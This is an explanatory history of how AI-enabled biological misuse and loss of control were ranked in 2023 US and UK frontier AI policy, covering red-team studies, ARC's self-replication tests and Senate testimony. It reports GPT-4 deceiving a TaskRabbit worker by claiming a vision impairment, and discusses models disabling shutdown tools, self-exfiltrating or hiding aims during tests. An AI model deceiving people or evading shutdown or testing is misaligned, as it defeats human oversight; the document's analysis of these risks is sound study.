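# How biological misuse came to headline US and UK frontier AI policy in 2023

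## What happened in 2023, and how can the prominence of a risk be measured?

In 2023 the US and UK governments issued their first policies on the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, the kind behind products such as ChatGPT. In most of the American texts, the first danger listed was that AI might help someone make a biological weapon. British officials named the same danger but usually alongside the danger that people might lose control of an advanced AI system. Loss of control also appeared in the American texts, but later and more briefly.

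Little in earlier policy suggested that biological misuse would become so prominent. In January 2023, the main American guidance on managing AI risk contained nothing about biological weapons and very little about losing control of AI. That March, the British government covered both risks in one sentence of a long white paper.

### Misuse and loss of control

The British government drew the distinction most plainly in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), its introduction to the conference it held at Bletchley Park that November. The government said it would focus on two categories of risk. One was misuse, where AI helps a "bad actor" with, for example, a biological or cyber attack. The other was loss of control, which could arise from advanced systems that people would want to keep in line with their values and intentions.

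In misuse, an AI system does what its user wants, and the user intends harm. For example, a chatbot might correctly tell someone who wants to start an epidemic which virus to choose, where to get it and how to grow it. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. A system running a company's computer network might disable the tool engineers would use to shut it down while it pursues the target the company set. People can also lose control without any resistance from the system, if staff hand over so many decisions that nobody can take them back. Researchers who worry about loss of control usually trace it to misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend.

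The two problems need different remedies. A developer can train a model to refuse questions about growing viruses, and a company that sells made-to-order DNA can check its customers, which helps even when the model has already answered. Neither step stops a system from disabling its own off switch. To prevent that, developers need ways to find out what a system is pursuing and a reliable way to shut it down. Some cases involve both problems. For instance, a person might deliberately release a model that can copy itself between computers.

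Three official terms come up constantly in the documents of 2023:

- CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, the usual government grouping for weapons of mass destruction. (A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.) The grouping makes counting awkward, since a sentence about CBRN weapons is only partly about biology.
- Frontier AI was the British government's term for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. For the summit, officials also kept in view some narrow systems, built for a single task, that might have dangerous abilities.
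- Red-teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it produce harmful or unintended results. A virologist might spend several days questioning a chatbot as a would-be attacker would, and then judge how useful the answers were.

### The events of 2023

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March | OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, releases its GPT-4 model along with an account of its safety tests |
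| 29 March | The British government publishes its white paper on AI regulation |
| 29 March | News outlets report an open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development |
| 16 May | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, testifies to a US Senate subcommittee |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement on extinction |
| 6 June | Researchers describe an exercise in which MIT students questioned chatbots about pandemic viruses |
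| 21 July | The White House announces voluntary commitments by seven AI companies |
| 25 July | Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, testifies to the same Senate subcommittee |
| 26 July | Anthropic publishes an account of its red-teaming on biological risks |
| August | The British government includes AI as a chronic risk in its National Risk Register |
| 16 October | RAND, an American research organisation, reports on a test of chatbots in planning biological attacks |
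| 26 October | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak gives a speech on the dangers and benefits of AI |
| 30 October | President Joe Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI |
| 1–2 November | The AI Safety Summit meets at Bletchley Park, where governments agree the Bletchley Declaration |
| 19 December | The US standards agency NIST asks for public comment on its tasks under the Executive Order |

Policy analysts soon treated several of these events as a single story. *Biosecurity in the Age of AI*, a policy brief by Janet Egan and Eric Rosenbach of Harvard's Belfer Center dated 6 November, opens with a paragraph covering Altman's call for regulation, Amodei's forecast and the Executive Order. Egan and Rosenbach then looked at what people were worried about and found that it was mostly future models.

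### Official texts before the spring of 2023

The White House published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* on 4 October 2022, presenting it as a guide to building and using automated systems in ways that protect the rights of the American public (Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer, 2022). It was responding to failures such as unsafe systems in patient care, hiring and credit algorithms that reproduce discrimination, and unchecked data collection by social media companies. The blueprint's five principles cover safe and effective systems, algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives.

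The principles and the text around them mention neither biological weapons nor loss of control. The principle on human alternatives is meant to let people reach a human who can correct a computer's decision, such as a rejected loan application, which is a separate matter from whether anyone can stop the computer. The principle on safety does allow for withdrawing a system from use as a result of testing and monitoring.

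The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department, followed in January with its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. The framework calls for systems that are reliable, safe, secure, accountable, explainable, fair and protective of privacy. It does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

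NIST said slightly more about control. It advised organisations to safely halt development and deployment where "catastrophic risks are present", and to resume only once they could manage those risks sufficiently. It also wanted them to be able to disengage or deactivate a system whose performance departs from its intended use. This is ordinary safety engineering, and NIST suggested learning from transport and healthcare. It did not discuss a system that might resist shutdown. In an appendix, NIST acknowledged that earlier guidance could not "confront the challenging risks related to generative AI", the type of AI that produces text and images.

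Both dangers do appear in the UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), the white paper of 29 March. Ministers proposed a central team to monitor risks that fall between existing regulators. Its work would include "high impact but low probability" risks, and they gave two examples: existential risks from artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a person's) and "AI biosecurity risks". That one sentence is the whole of the direct comparison. When the same ministers wanted to illustrate what AI could do wrong, they chose six other cases:

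- fake pornographic video
- a chatbot that recommends a dangerous activity
- biased credit scoring
- household devices that gather private conversations
- disinformation
- cyber attacks

The white paper has a further passage on alignment, the research field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The government noted that developers were exploring ways to build alignment into their models and called this an important area of research. The paper has no comparable passage on biosecurity. Ministers thought it was too early to take specific regulatory action on the large language models behind chatbots, but they suggested tracking the computing power that developers use in training, perhaps with a legal duty to report models above a certain size. Seven months later, Executive Order 14110 included a broadly similar reporting rule.

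Official texts had therefore not given biological misuse more prominence than other risks. If anything, they had given slightly more to loss of control, since NIST had written about shutting systems down and the British had written about alignment. But the idea of biological misuse was already in circulation. The Belfer Center recalled that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had said in September 2022 that the biggest issue with AI would be its use in biological conflict.

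### The pause letter and the extinction statement

Two public statements in the spring of 2023, neither from a government, pushed a much larger fear into the news. On the day of the British white paper, Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed an open letter calling on developers to stop work on more powerful AI systems for six months. The organiser was the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. In the letter, the signatories asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation, but they made no argument about biological weapons.

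The letter had weaknesses as a measure of expert opinion, and its organisers admitted some of them within days. On 31 March the Future of Life Institute (2023) wrote that not all signatories agreed completely with the letter. It also said that the letter had spread on social media before its planned release and that people had maliciously added false names to the list. The institute said it had since improved its checks and that the names at the top were genuine. No government adopted the pause the letter called for.

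On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a shorter statement, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the first signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two winners of the Turing Award for computer science, along with Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), in the New York Times, reported more than 350 signatories. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the Center explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement might open up discussion.

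The sentence is too short to explain how the extinction would happen. It mentions pandemics only as a comparison for severity, not as something AI might cause. Scientists could sign it whether they feared runaway AI or terrorists using AI to engineer a virus. Officials who took the warning seriously still had to decide which specific threats to guard against.

### Four measures of prominence

Whether one risk "led" another in a policy text depends on what the reader counts. Four things are fairly easy to check: the risk's position in a list, the amount of space it gets, how strongly the claims about it are hedged, and whether a duty, an office or a budget came with it.

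A risk's position in a list is quick to check but easy to overread, because writers often order lists by habit. "Chemical" comes first in CBRN however serious the author considers biological risk, and the phrase "biological or cyber-attacks" in the British summit introduction happens to be alphabetical. Coming first is better evidence of priority when it recurs across many documents.

The space a document gives a risk can be measured in words, paragraphs or whole sections, but the result depends on which version of the document is used. *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) is a summary by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group. It describes the eight July commitments without mentioning biology, although biological risk came first in the list of dangers the companies agreed to test for.

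Hedging is how cautiously a source states the risk. The British white paper is near the cautious end because it explicitly calls the risk "low probability". Amodei is near the other end because he told senators that AI might widen access to large-scale biological attack in two to three years. A forecast with a date is a stronger claim than a bare "could", and later evidence can count against it.

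The remaining measure is a risk's practical consequences, meaning who has to act, which body does the work, and with what money. The July commitments were weak by this measure because, as EPIC observed, the White House gave no method of holding the companies to them. Gill and Shepley (2023) of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, quoted Sunak as saying in October that "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate". Companies in Britain thus faced no new duty, but the government created an AI Safety Institute, which it later described, in its response to the white paper consultation, as the first government-backed organisation of its kind anywhere.

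The white paper's single sentence on loss of control and biological misuse shows how the four measures work together. Loss of control ranks higher on position because the sentence mentions existential risk from AI first. The two risks tie on the other three measures, since the white paper gives each a few words, labels both as low probability, and promises to monitor both.

The measures diverge more in longer documents, partly because of how people write policy. An unfamiliar or disputed danger takes more explaining, so it can receive many pages that are also heavily hedged, and the length may be a sign of doubt. A danger that officials already understand may need only a clause and an instruction to an agency. Politicians can also speak freely about extinction, whereas a text that many governments must sign tends to keep only wording that all of them will accept.

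When the measures conflict, duties, offices and budgets deserve the most weight, because officials have to defend them to the people who pay for them or must comply with them. Even these can mislead, since a count of named risks would miss a general requirement to red-team a model before release, though such testing may turn up signs of either danger.

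## What were officials shown about AI and biological weapons?

By the autumn of 2023, the evidence that AI might help someone make a biological weapon came mainly from five sources: a 2022 chemistry study, OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, a classroom exercise at MIT, a study commissioned by Anthropic, and a box of test tubes that a visitor carried into the White House. Nobody made a weapon in these cases. The cases showed what software could suggest and how well chatbots could answer questions, but most lacked a proper comparison with what the same person could have found on the internet.

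### A drug-discovery program that looked for poisons

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company, uses AI to search for new medicines. In 2020 it was invited to tell a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons how such software might be misused. Its chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, decided to try misusing theirs. The program normally avoids toxic molecules. One night they had it look for toxic molecules instead, and it produced 40,000 candidates in less than six hours, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The candidates included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and many new molecules that the program rated as more toxic than VX.

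Those ratings were only predictions. The scientists made none of the molecules, ran no laboratory tests and chose not to refine the list. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown how ideas that work in theory can fail in practice. The study also concerned chemicals rather than biological agents, and its software was a specialised design tool, unlike ChatGPT.

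It still reached many officials. A later set of slides by Ekins, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, lists the White House science office and the National Security Council in March 2022, followed by the Australia Group (governments that coordinate export controls on chemical and biological materials), the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency and a phone call with the FBI. So people at the White House were hearing about AI and weapons of mass destruction eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

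### Experts and students question the chatbots

In March 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a long safety document released with the model, gave the first detailed account of testing a chatbot for weapons risks. OpenAI had consulted more than 50 outside experts, in subjects from fairness to nuclear risk. Some of them tested whether GPT-4 could give useful information to someone seeking nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. They put a set of questions to both the model and ordinary search engines, and found that GPT-4 sometimes saved several hours of research without losing accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the main danger was the model's ability to find public but obscure information quickly and explain it to a non-expert.

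The same testers found that many answers were too vague to use, impractical or false, and that longer answers were more likely to contain errors. They could not get the model to design new biochemical substances. OpenAI added that, besides information, an attacker needs materials and laboratory equipment that are often hard to obtain. The company did not publish the number of questions. It also did not separate the biological results from those for the other three kinds of weapon, so the hours saved may have come from any of the four.

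In a separate test, a chemist connected GPT-4 to tools for searching scientific papers and commercial catalogues. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, the system found similar compounds on sale, and the chemist had one delivered. OpenAI warned that someone could do the same starting from a dangerous compound.

Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, one of the testers, spent about ten hours with GPT-4, mostly with a version that lacked the final safeguards. "I didn't think it was that scary," she told Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried...*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Kahn's field is the risk of accidental conflict between countries, so her impression is weak evidence of what a virologist would have found. John Burden, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, doubted that research was the biggest obstacle for a would-be attacker,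 though he worried about the time a chatbot could save. He also said he had never seen a company devote actual paragraphs to what a specific system could do in this area.

OpenAI acknowledged that its way of finding testers probably favoured risks already "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". The group of people involved was fairly small. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) thanks Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, among others, for comments on drafts, and RAND later ran a test of its own.

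*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described an hour-long exercise held on an MIT course three months after GPT-4's release. Three groups of three or four non-scientist students and instructors used GPT-4 and other chatbots to explore how someone might cause a pandemic. Within the hour, the chatbots had named four viruses that experts consider potential pandemic threats, outlined how scientists produce such viruses and suggested where to find materials and technical help. Some of the chatbots occasionally refused, but one group met no refusals.

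Based on this exercise, Soice and colleagues expected chatbots to make pandemic viruses widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists credibly identified such viruses. Their evidence supports a more modest claim. They described the session as a qualitative classroom exercise rather than a rigorous experiment. No group worked without chatbots, and the students could also use search engines on their own devices, so the exercise cannot show how much the chatbots added. The students had already heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics, and nobody attempted any laboratory work. The researchers also accepted that chatbots could not yet show a non-expert how to reliably cause a pandemic, and they thought none of the four viruses was especially likely to cause a deliberate one.

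*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, another paper from June 2023, was more cautious. It left open whether chatbots at the time taught dangerous subjects better than a search engine. It said they might eventually do so because they can combine many sources, adjust explanations for beginners and raise points that users did not know to ask about.

### The Anthropic and Gryphon study

Anthropic's study involved far more expert time than the MIT exercise. The company hired Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity research firm, to test its models. *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023), written for a forum that Senator Chuck Schumer held on 6 December, gives the fullest public description. Officials who worked on Biden's Executive Order or the Bletchley summit could not have read it beforehand, because the order had been signed and the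 summit was over by then, but some had probably heard the findings in private.

Gryphon had been working with AI developers since February. Its staff, who included specialists in virology and microbiology, wrote several dozen questions about the knowledge an attacker would need at each stage of developing and using a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), posted on 26 July, reports that experts spent more than 150 hours on the work over six months. They used a private version of the model without the public version's monitoring.

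A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, so the team put every question to the model at least ten times. It answered almost all of them accurately at least sometimes, and some critical ones nearly every time. It also made frequent mistakes and invented some answers. One team member, who had worked as a postdoctoral researcher on a virus capable of causing a pandemic, judged that the models could help with common laboratory problems at about a postdoctoral level.

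Being right "at least sometimes" is a fairly low standard. A model with a one-in-five chance of answering a question correctly has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of giving at least one correct answer in ten independent attempts. A specialist marking the answers will spot the correct ones, but a novice may not.

The difficulty grows when one step depends on another. If a project needed 20 correct answers in a row and the model got each one right 90% of the time, the chance of getting all 20 right would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Anthropic likewise noted that harm often requires many accurate pieces of information together. But this calculation overstates the difficulty, because a careful user can repeat a question or check the answer against published work.

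To see how quickly the models were changing, Gryphon and the developers also tested versions that simulated the performance of models from several months or a year earlier, using more than a dozen questions asked 10,000 times. The simulated older models did significantly worse. Casagrande took this to mean that the next generation, perhaps due within a year, would make fewer mistakes. He wrote that the team would probably have concluded that the risk was low if it had done its study a year earlier, and might have found models that "could truly aid misuse" if it had done the study a year later.

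Anthropic published a slower forecast. The company thought that models without safeguards could already speed up an attacker's work compared with the internet alone, and make possible some tasks the attacker could not otherwise do. Both effects were "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and Anthropic worried that without safeguards the danger might become real in two to three years. Amodei had given senators much the same forecast the day before. Anthropic also reported that changes in training meaningfully reduced harmful answers and that filters made dangerous information harder to piece together.

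### How far can a few model versions support a forecast?

Asking a question 10,000 times gives a very precise score for each version. If p is the true chance of a correct answer and n is the number of attempts, the typical random error in the measured score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a question that a model gets right half the time, the error is about 16 percentage points with ten attempts and half a point with 10,000. Casagrande's wording leaves unclear whether each question was asked 10,000 times or that was the total for all questions, but even in the second case the error would be only about two points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain a large gap between the old versions and the new one.

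Repeating a test does not add more model versions, however, and a forecast depends on the shape of the trend across versions. Suppose a model scored 30% a year ago and scores 60% today. A straight line reaches 90% next year, but a curve that flattens as the easy questions run out might stop at 70% and fit both results just as well. A third or fourth version would rule out only a few of the possible curves. Casagrande gave neither the scores nor the number of versions in his statement, so readers could not plot the trend themselves.

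A model could answer every question correctly and still give an attacker little uplift, if a search engine would have led the same person to the same facts. Casagrande said the question study could not settle whether this was the case, and he called the absence of large experimental comparisons "a major shortcoming of our work so far". RAND had begun a comparison with Gryphon's help, but with few teams. Anthropic had said in July that it was very important to run this kind of comparison repeatedly. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes later trials in which a control group had only basic internet resources.

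The study gave officials good reason not to rely on the chatbots' current mistakes. Errors that made a model useless to an attacker in 2023 might be gone from its successor, and a rule written that year would mostly apply to successors. The study gave much weaker support for any particular date. In November, Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) concluded that the public evidence was not yet enough to show that chatbots would increase the risk of bioterrorism. Casagrande told Semafor that the models were "a lot more capable than I thought they would be". Anthropic declined to comment further on the findings.

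### Private briefings and a box of test tubes

Some officials knew more than the public did. Anthropic called the details of its findings "highly sensitive" and left them out of its post, but said it was briefing governments and other AI laboratories on them. It did not name the officials or say what it had shown them. Publishing a full list of questions and good answers would have been useful to an attacker, but the secrecy meant that outside scientists could not check whether the private evidence was any stronger than the published summary.

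The most vivid briefing is known only from later accounts. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reports that Casagrande went to the White House grounds to brief officials on how AI could teach people to make dangerous viruses, carrying a black box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube. The box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could have started a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe.

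A second press account, *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, carried on the MIT Media Lab's website, attributes the box to Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist behind the classroom exercise. In this account, Esvelt asked ChatGPT for help, put the unassembled materials into test tubes and gave the box to a colleague, who took it to a White House meeting on biological risks. The two accounts almost certainly describe the same box. If so, the demonstration used OpenAI's chatbot and was separate from Gryphon's study for Anthropic.

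The date of the visit is less certain. The article on the MIT site gives only the year, 2023. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a later online essay, puts the visit in the spring, but its wording is so close to Bloomberg's that it may not be an independent source. Casagrande did not mention the visit in his statement to Schumer's forum.

The box was weaker evidence than the study. Esvelt was already an expert and could tell good instructions from bad, so his success is little evidence of what a novice could do with the same chatbot. No one assembled the contents, either. But the tubes did show that a person could act on a chatbot's advice and obtain real materials, which written answers alone could not prove.

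### The nearest equivalent for loss of control

The main similar demonstration of loss of control available to officials was in the GPT-4 system card, which also described OpenAI's weapons tests. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, test whether the model could copy itself to other computers and acquire money or other resources on its own. ARC connected GPT-4 to a program that could run code and gave it tasks such as installing a language model on a new server. OpenAI reported that the model was "ineffective" at self-replication, although ARC had not tested the final version or been able to give the model extra training for the tasks. The system card gave this subject and the weapons tests about the same amount of space.

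One episode from the ARC test became famous. GPT-4 messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was, and it replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker then solved the puzzle. Vice's headline, *GPT4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker*, was typical.

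GPT-4 had more human help than such headlines suggested. Barnes, who led the ARC team, explained in the interview *Crash Testing GPT-4* that the model had no good way to use the internet, so a person browsed on its instructions. The testers sometimes also chose the best of several outputs or corrected particular kinds of mistake. They did this to learn what the model might do once other people had built better tools for it. By the time the interview appeared in June, OpenAI had released browsing plug-ins.

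The team's full report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), confirmed that the models were well short of the danger level. The researchers built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave each 12 tasks. The agents completed only the easiest. In a simulated attempt to steal a student's password, with the student's consent, one agent researched a different person with the same name. The researchers judged the agents "far from capable" of surviving and spreading on their own, but would not offer the same assurance about the next generation of models.

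In both the biological and self-replication findings, the models of 2023 fell short and the testers worried about later ones. But Gryphon could cite measured improvement over earlier versions, and Anthropic had given a rough date for the danger. ARC had published no such comparison and gave no date.

The two sets of tests also left different things unproved. Gryphon measured whether a chatbot could help a person who wanted to cause mass death. Officials already had evidence that such people exist, since the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s. ARC measured whether a model could copy itself when told to, and Kinniment and colleagues overrode the models' refusals to see what the agents could do. Even a complete success would not have shown whether a model would try to copy itself without instructions. Barnes said the team was mostly testing abilities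 and planned to do more work on alignment later.

OpenAI relied mainly on theory for that missing step. The theory was that money, computing power and continued operation are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system might seek them whatever its developers had intended. Some early experiments supported this, but the evidence was less concrete than a terrorist group's history. Anthropic's July post also treated deception by AI systems as a danger likely to come later than biological misuse.

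## What did AI company leaders and scientists tell the Senate?

Witnesses mentioned biological weapons at three Senate hearings in 2023, but only Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who testified in July, made them his main subject. The two computer scientists who testified with him were more worried about losing control of AI, but the news reports that followed focused on Amodei and biological weapons.

### Matheny's list of threats

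Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, testified to the Senate Homeland Security Committee on 8 March, six days before OpenAI released GPT-4. He had previously directed a US intelligence research agency and worked at the White House. In his testimony, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023), he named three grave dangers he thought the country was unprepared for: new cyber weapons, large-scale disinformation and the design of advanced biological weapons.

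Biosecurity also came last among Matheny's eight recommendations. The others included tracking the powerful computers used for AI, gathering more intelligence on foreign developers and considering a regulatory framework. He wanted more spending on biosecurity because someone might use AI to design pathogens "much more destructive than those found in nature". The tests of GPT-4 instead examined whether a chatbot could guide a person with little expertise. Designing a new pathogen is more likely to be work for skilled scientists. Matheny gave references for the American lead in AI, Chinese strategy and military uses of AI, but none for the biological claim.

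He did not mention chemical or nuclear weapons, and he said very little about control. He came closest when he recommended that federal agencies require safety measures in the AI systems they buy, so that the systems do not misbehave "due to accidents or adversaries".

Matheny gave biology more prominence in other testimony that spring. On 28 February, he had told the House intelligence committee that synthetic biology and AI were two significant threats to national security (Matheny, 2023, *RAND President and CEO Presenting to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*). On 19 April, he told a Senate Armed Services subcommittee that what kept him up at night was the use of AI to develop cyber weapons and bioweapons "for which we don't have reliable defenses" (Matheny, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*). That sentence no longer included disinformation. He also thought the models involved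 would most likely be stolen from the United States or built with American technology.

The March hearing was mostly about other topics. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the committee's chairman, Gary Peters, opened it by warning about biased uses of AI and misuse by foreign adversaries. But Amodei cited Matheny's warning to senators in July.

### Altman and the licensing threshold

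Sam Altman of OpenAI testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May 2023, with Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. The hearing lasted almost three hours, and Altman mentioned biological weapons in only one sentence. Most of the discussion was about elections, jobs, privacy, copyright and the mistakes Congress had made with social media, according to the committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

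Early on, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, gave Altman an opening to talk about loss of control by quoting his view that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and asked about his biggest nightmare. Altman talked at length about employment and described GPT-4 as a tool that people had a great deal of control over. Marcus pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman then said the industry might "cause significant harm to the world", but did not explain how.

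Altman was more specific when senators asked him what a law should contain. John Kennedy wanted two or three rules in plain English. He had asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might, deliberately or not, use the technology to kill everyone. Altman proposed three measures:

- a new agency that would license any effort above a certain level of capability, and could take the licence away
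- safety standards based on tests for dangerous abilities
- audits by independent experts

His example of a dangerous ability was that a model could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. A model would have to pass tests for such abilities before release.

Later, Jon Ossoff asked Altman to define which systems a law should cover. Altman said the easiest measure would be the amount of computing power used in training, but he would prefer to list abilities that would make a model subject to licensing. When Ossoff asked which abilities, Altman wanted to send a considered answer afterwards, but Ossoff pressed him for an opinion. Altman first suggested a model that can persuade or manipulate people, and then one that could "help create novel biological agents". Ossoff moved on to whether police might use AI to predict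 crimes.

Altman named biological agents as a trigger for licensing, although he was speaking off the cuff and mentioned persuasion first. He proposed self-replication as a test that models must pass before release, not as a trigger, so a developer whose model fell below the licensing threshold might never have to take it. But both ideas were part of the same scheme, and he raised self-replication earlier and without prompting.

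Neither idea got much attention at the hearing. Near the end, Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, read out a list he had been keeping of harms AI might cause: lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinions, and damage to elections. Marcus said the witnesses had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk", and Altman agreed that they had spent most of the time on current risks. Blumenthal added that they had not dealt with national security, on which he said he had received many classified briefings as a member of the Armed Services Committee.

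The press concentrated on Altman's willingness to accept regulation. The Associated Press report *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (O'Brien, 2023) began with his statement that government intervention would be critical. The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023) put the proposed agency in its headline. Altman later abandoned this position. In May 2025, he told senators that government approval of models before release would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025).

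### Amodei's three time horizons

The same subcommittee met again on 25 July, four days after the White House announced its voluntary commitments. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, divided the risks of AI by how soon he expected them:

| Horizon | Risks |
|---|---|
| Short term: present now or very soon | Privacy, copyright, bias, factual errors, misinformation and propaganda |
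| Medium term: two to three years | Misuse of AI's scientific skill for large-scale destruction, particularly with biology; shifts in the balance of power between nations |
| Long term: no date given | Difficulty controlling autonomous systems, including a possible threat to humanity as a whole |

He said he most wanted to draw senators' attention to the medium-term risks. In his spoken remarks, he said these had an "alarming combination of imminence and severity". Bias was a more immediate risk but less deadly, while loss of control might be deadlier but seemed further off.

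Amodei's evidence was the study Gryphon Scientific had carried out for Anthropic. He wrote that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks, and the study examined whether AI could supply it. He reported that AI models at the time could fill in some of the steps, but "incompletely and unreliably", and he called this the first sign of risk. He gave senators no scores or examples in public but offered them private briefings. He said that Anthropic had briefed government officials and private research institutes, and that all of them found the results disquieting.

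Amodei's claim about knowledge that could not be found on Google was stronger than the public evidence for it. A specialist may well know that a certain laboratory trick is not in textbooks, but Casagrande later acknowledged that the study could not show what a search engine would have found.

Amodei then wrote that "a straightforward extrapolation" to the systems of two or three years later suggested a substantial risk that AI would fill in all the missing pieces. Elsewhere in the statement, he suggested measuring an AI system's power roughly by multiplying the number of chips used in training, their speed and the efficiency of the algorithms. He expected fast progress because the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was doubling every year.

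Multiplying those rates gives growth of between about 5.7 times a year (2 × √2 × 2) and 20 times a year (5 × 2 × 2). The inputs to Amodei's extrapolation would therefore reach 32 times their starting point after two years at the slow rate, or 8,000 times after three years at the fast rate, a 250-fold difference. Either figure would mean very rapid progress, which supports his general point that Congress should write rules for future systems. But neither can be used to work out how much more reliable a model would become at the difficult steps in making a weapon, because he did not say how the error rate fell as the inputs grew.

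The written forecast also said that AI might fill in the missing pieces "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place", which could widen the range of people with the "technical capability" for a large attack. Amodei's spoken version was shorter and more alarming. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), a separate volume on the July hearing, he told senators that AI might fill in all the pieces, "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks". He left out the condition about safeguards and spoke of people carrying out attacks rather than having the technical capability for them. He did say soon afterwards that Anthropic had put safeguards on its own models. Most people who heard or read about the testimony would have encountered the spoken version.

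Chemical, nuclear and cyber misuse received much less attention. Amodei wrote that he and his colleagues "suspect that similar misuse may be possible" in those fields, but cited no study of them.

### Near risks as practice for distant ones

Amodei wrote that long-term risks such as loss of control might sound like science fiction but were "at least potentially real", and he reminded senators that he had signed the statement on extinction. He concentrated on nearer-term risks because he thought the long-term ones were too abstract and distant to approach easily through policy. He suggested that it might be best to deal with them "indirectly by addressing more imminent risks that serve as practice for them".

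His main proposal was to require new models to pass safety tests both during training and before release, with outside experts carrying out some of the tests. He said national security risks such as biological misuse "should have top priority". He presented other tests as optional, saying they "could" cover bias, privacy and child safety, and "could measure the capacity for autonomous systems to escape control". He mentioned the Alignment Research Center, which had tested GPT-4 for self-replication, as a group already trying to develop tests for escape.

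There is a reasonable case for this approach. To test models for either biological misuse or loss of control, an agency needs access to unreleased models, staff who understand them and the legal power to delay a release. Congress was more likely to create such an agency for a danger that senators could picture, and once it existed, officials could add tests without having to make the whole case for it again. Companies would also get used to stopping at fixed points during training to check what a model could do. Amodei also recommended stronger protection against the theft of models, which would help contain a dangerous system whatever made it dangerous.

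But some of the practice gained from testing for dangerous knowledge would not carry over to testing for hidden aims. Even a very skilled agency could have no method for detecting a hidden aim, because a model trying to avoid correction might behave well during the test.

The approach also depends on biological misuse becoming serious some years before loss of control, as Amodei assumed, so that there is time to learn from it. Yoshua Bengio, who testified immediately after him, thought that loss of control might arrive "in as little as a few years". If so, the two problems could arrive at almost the same time, leaving little time to learn from the first.

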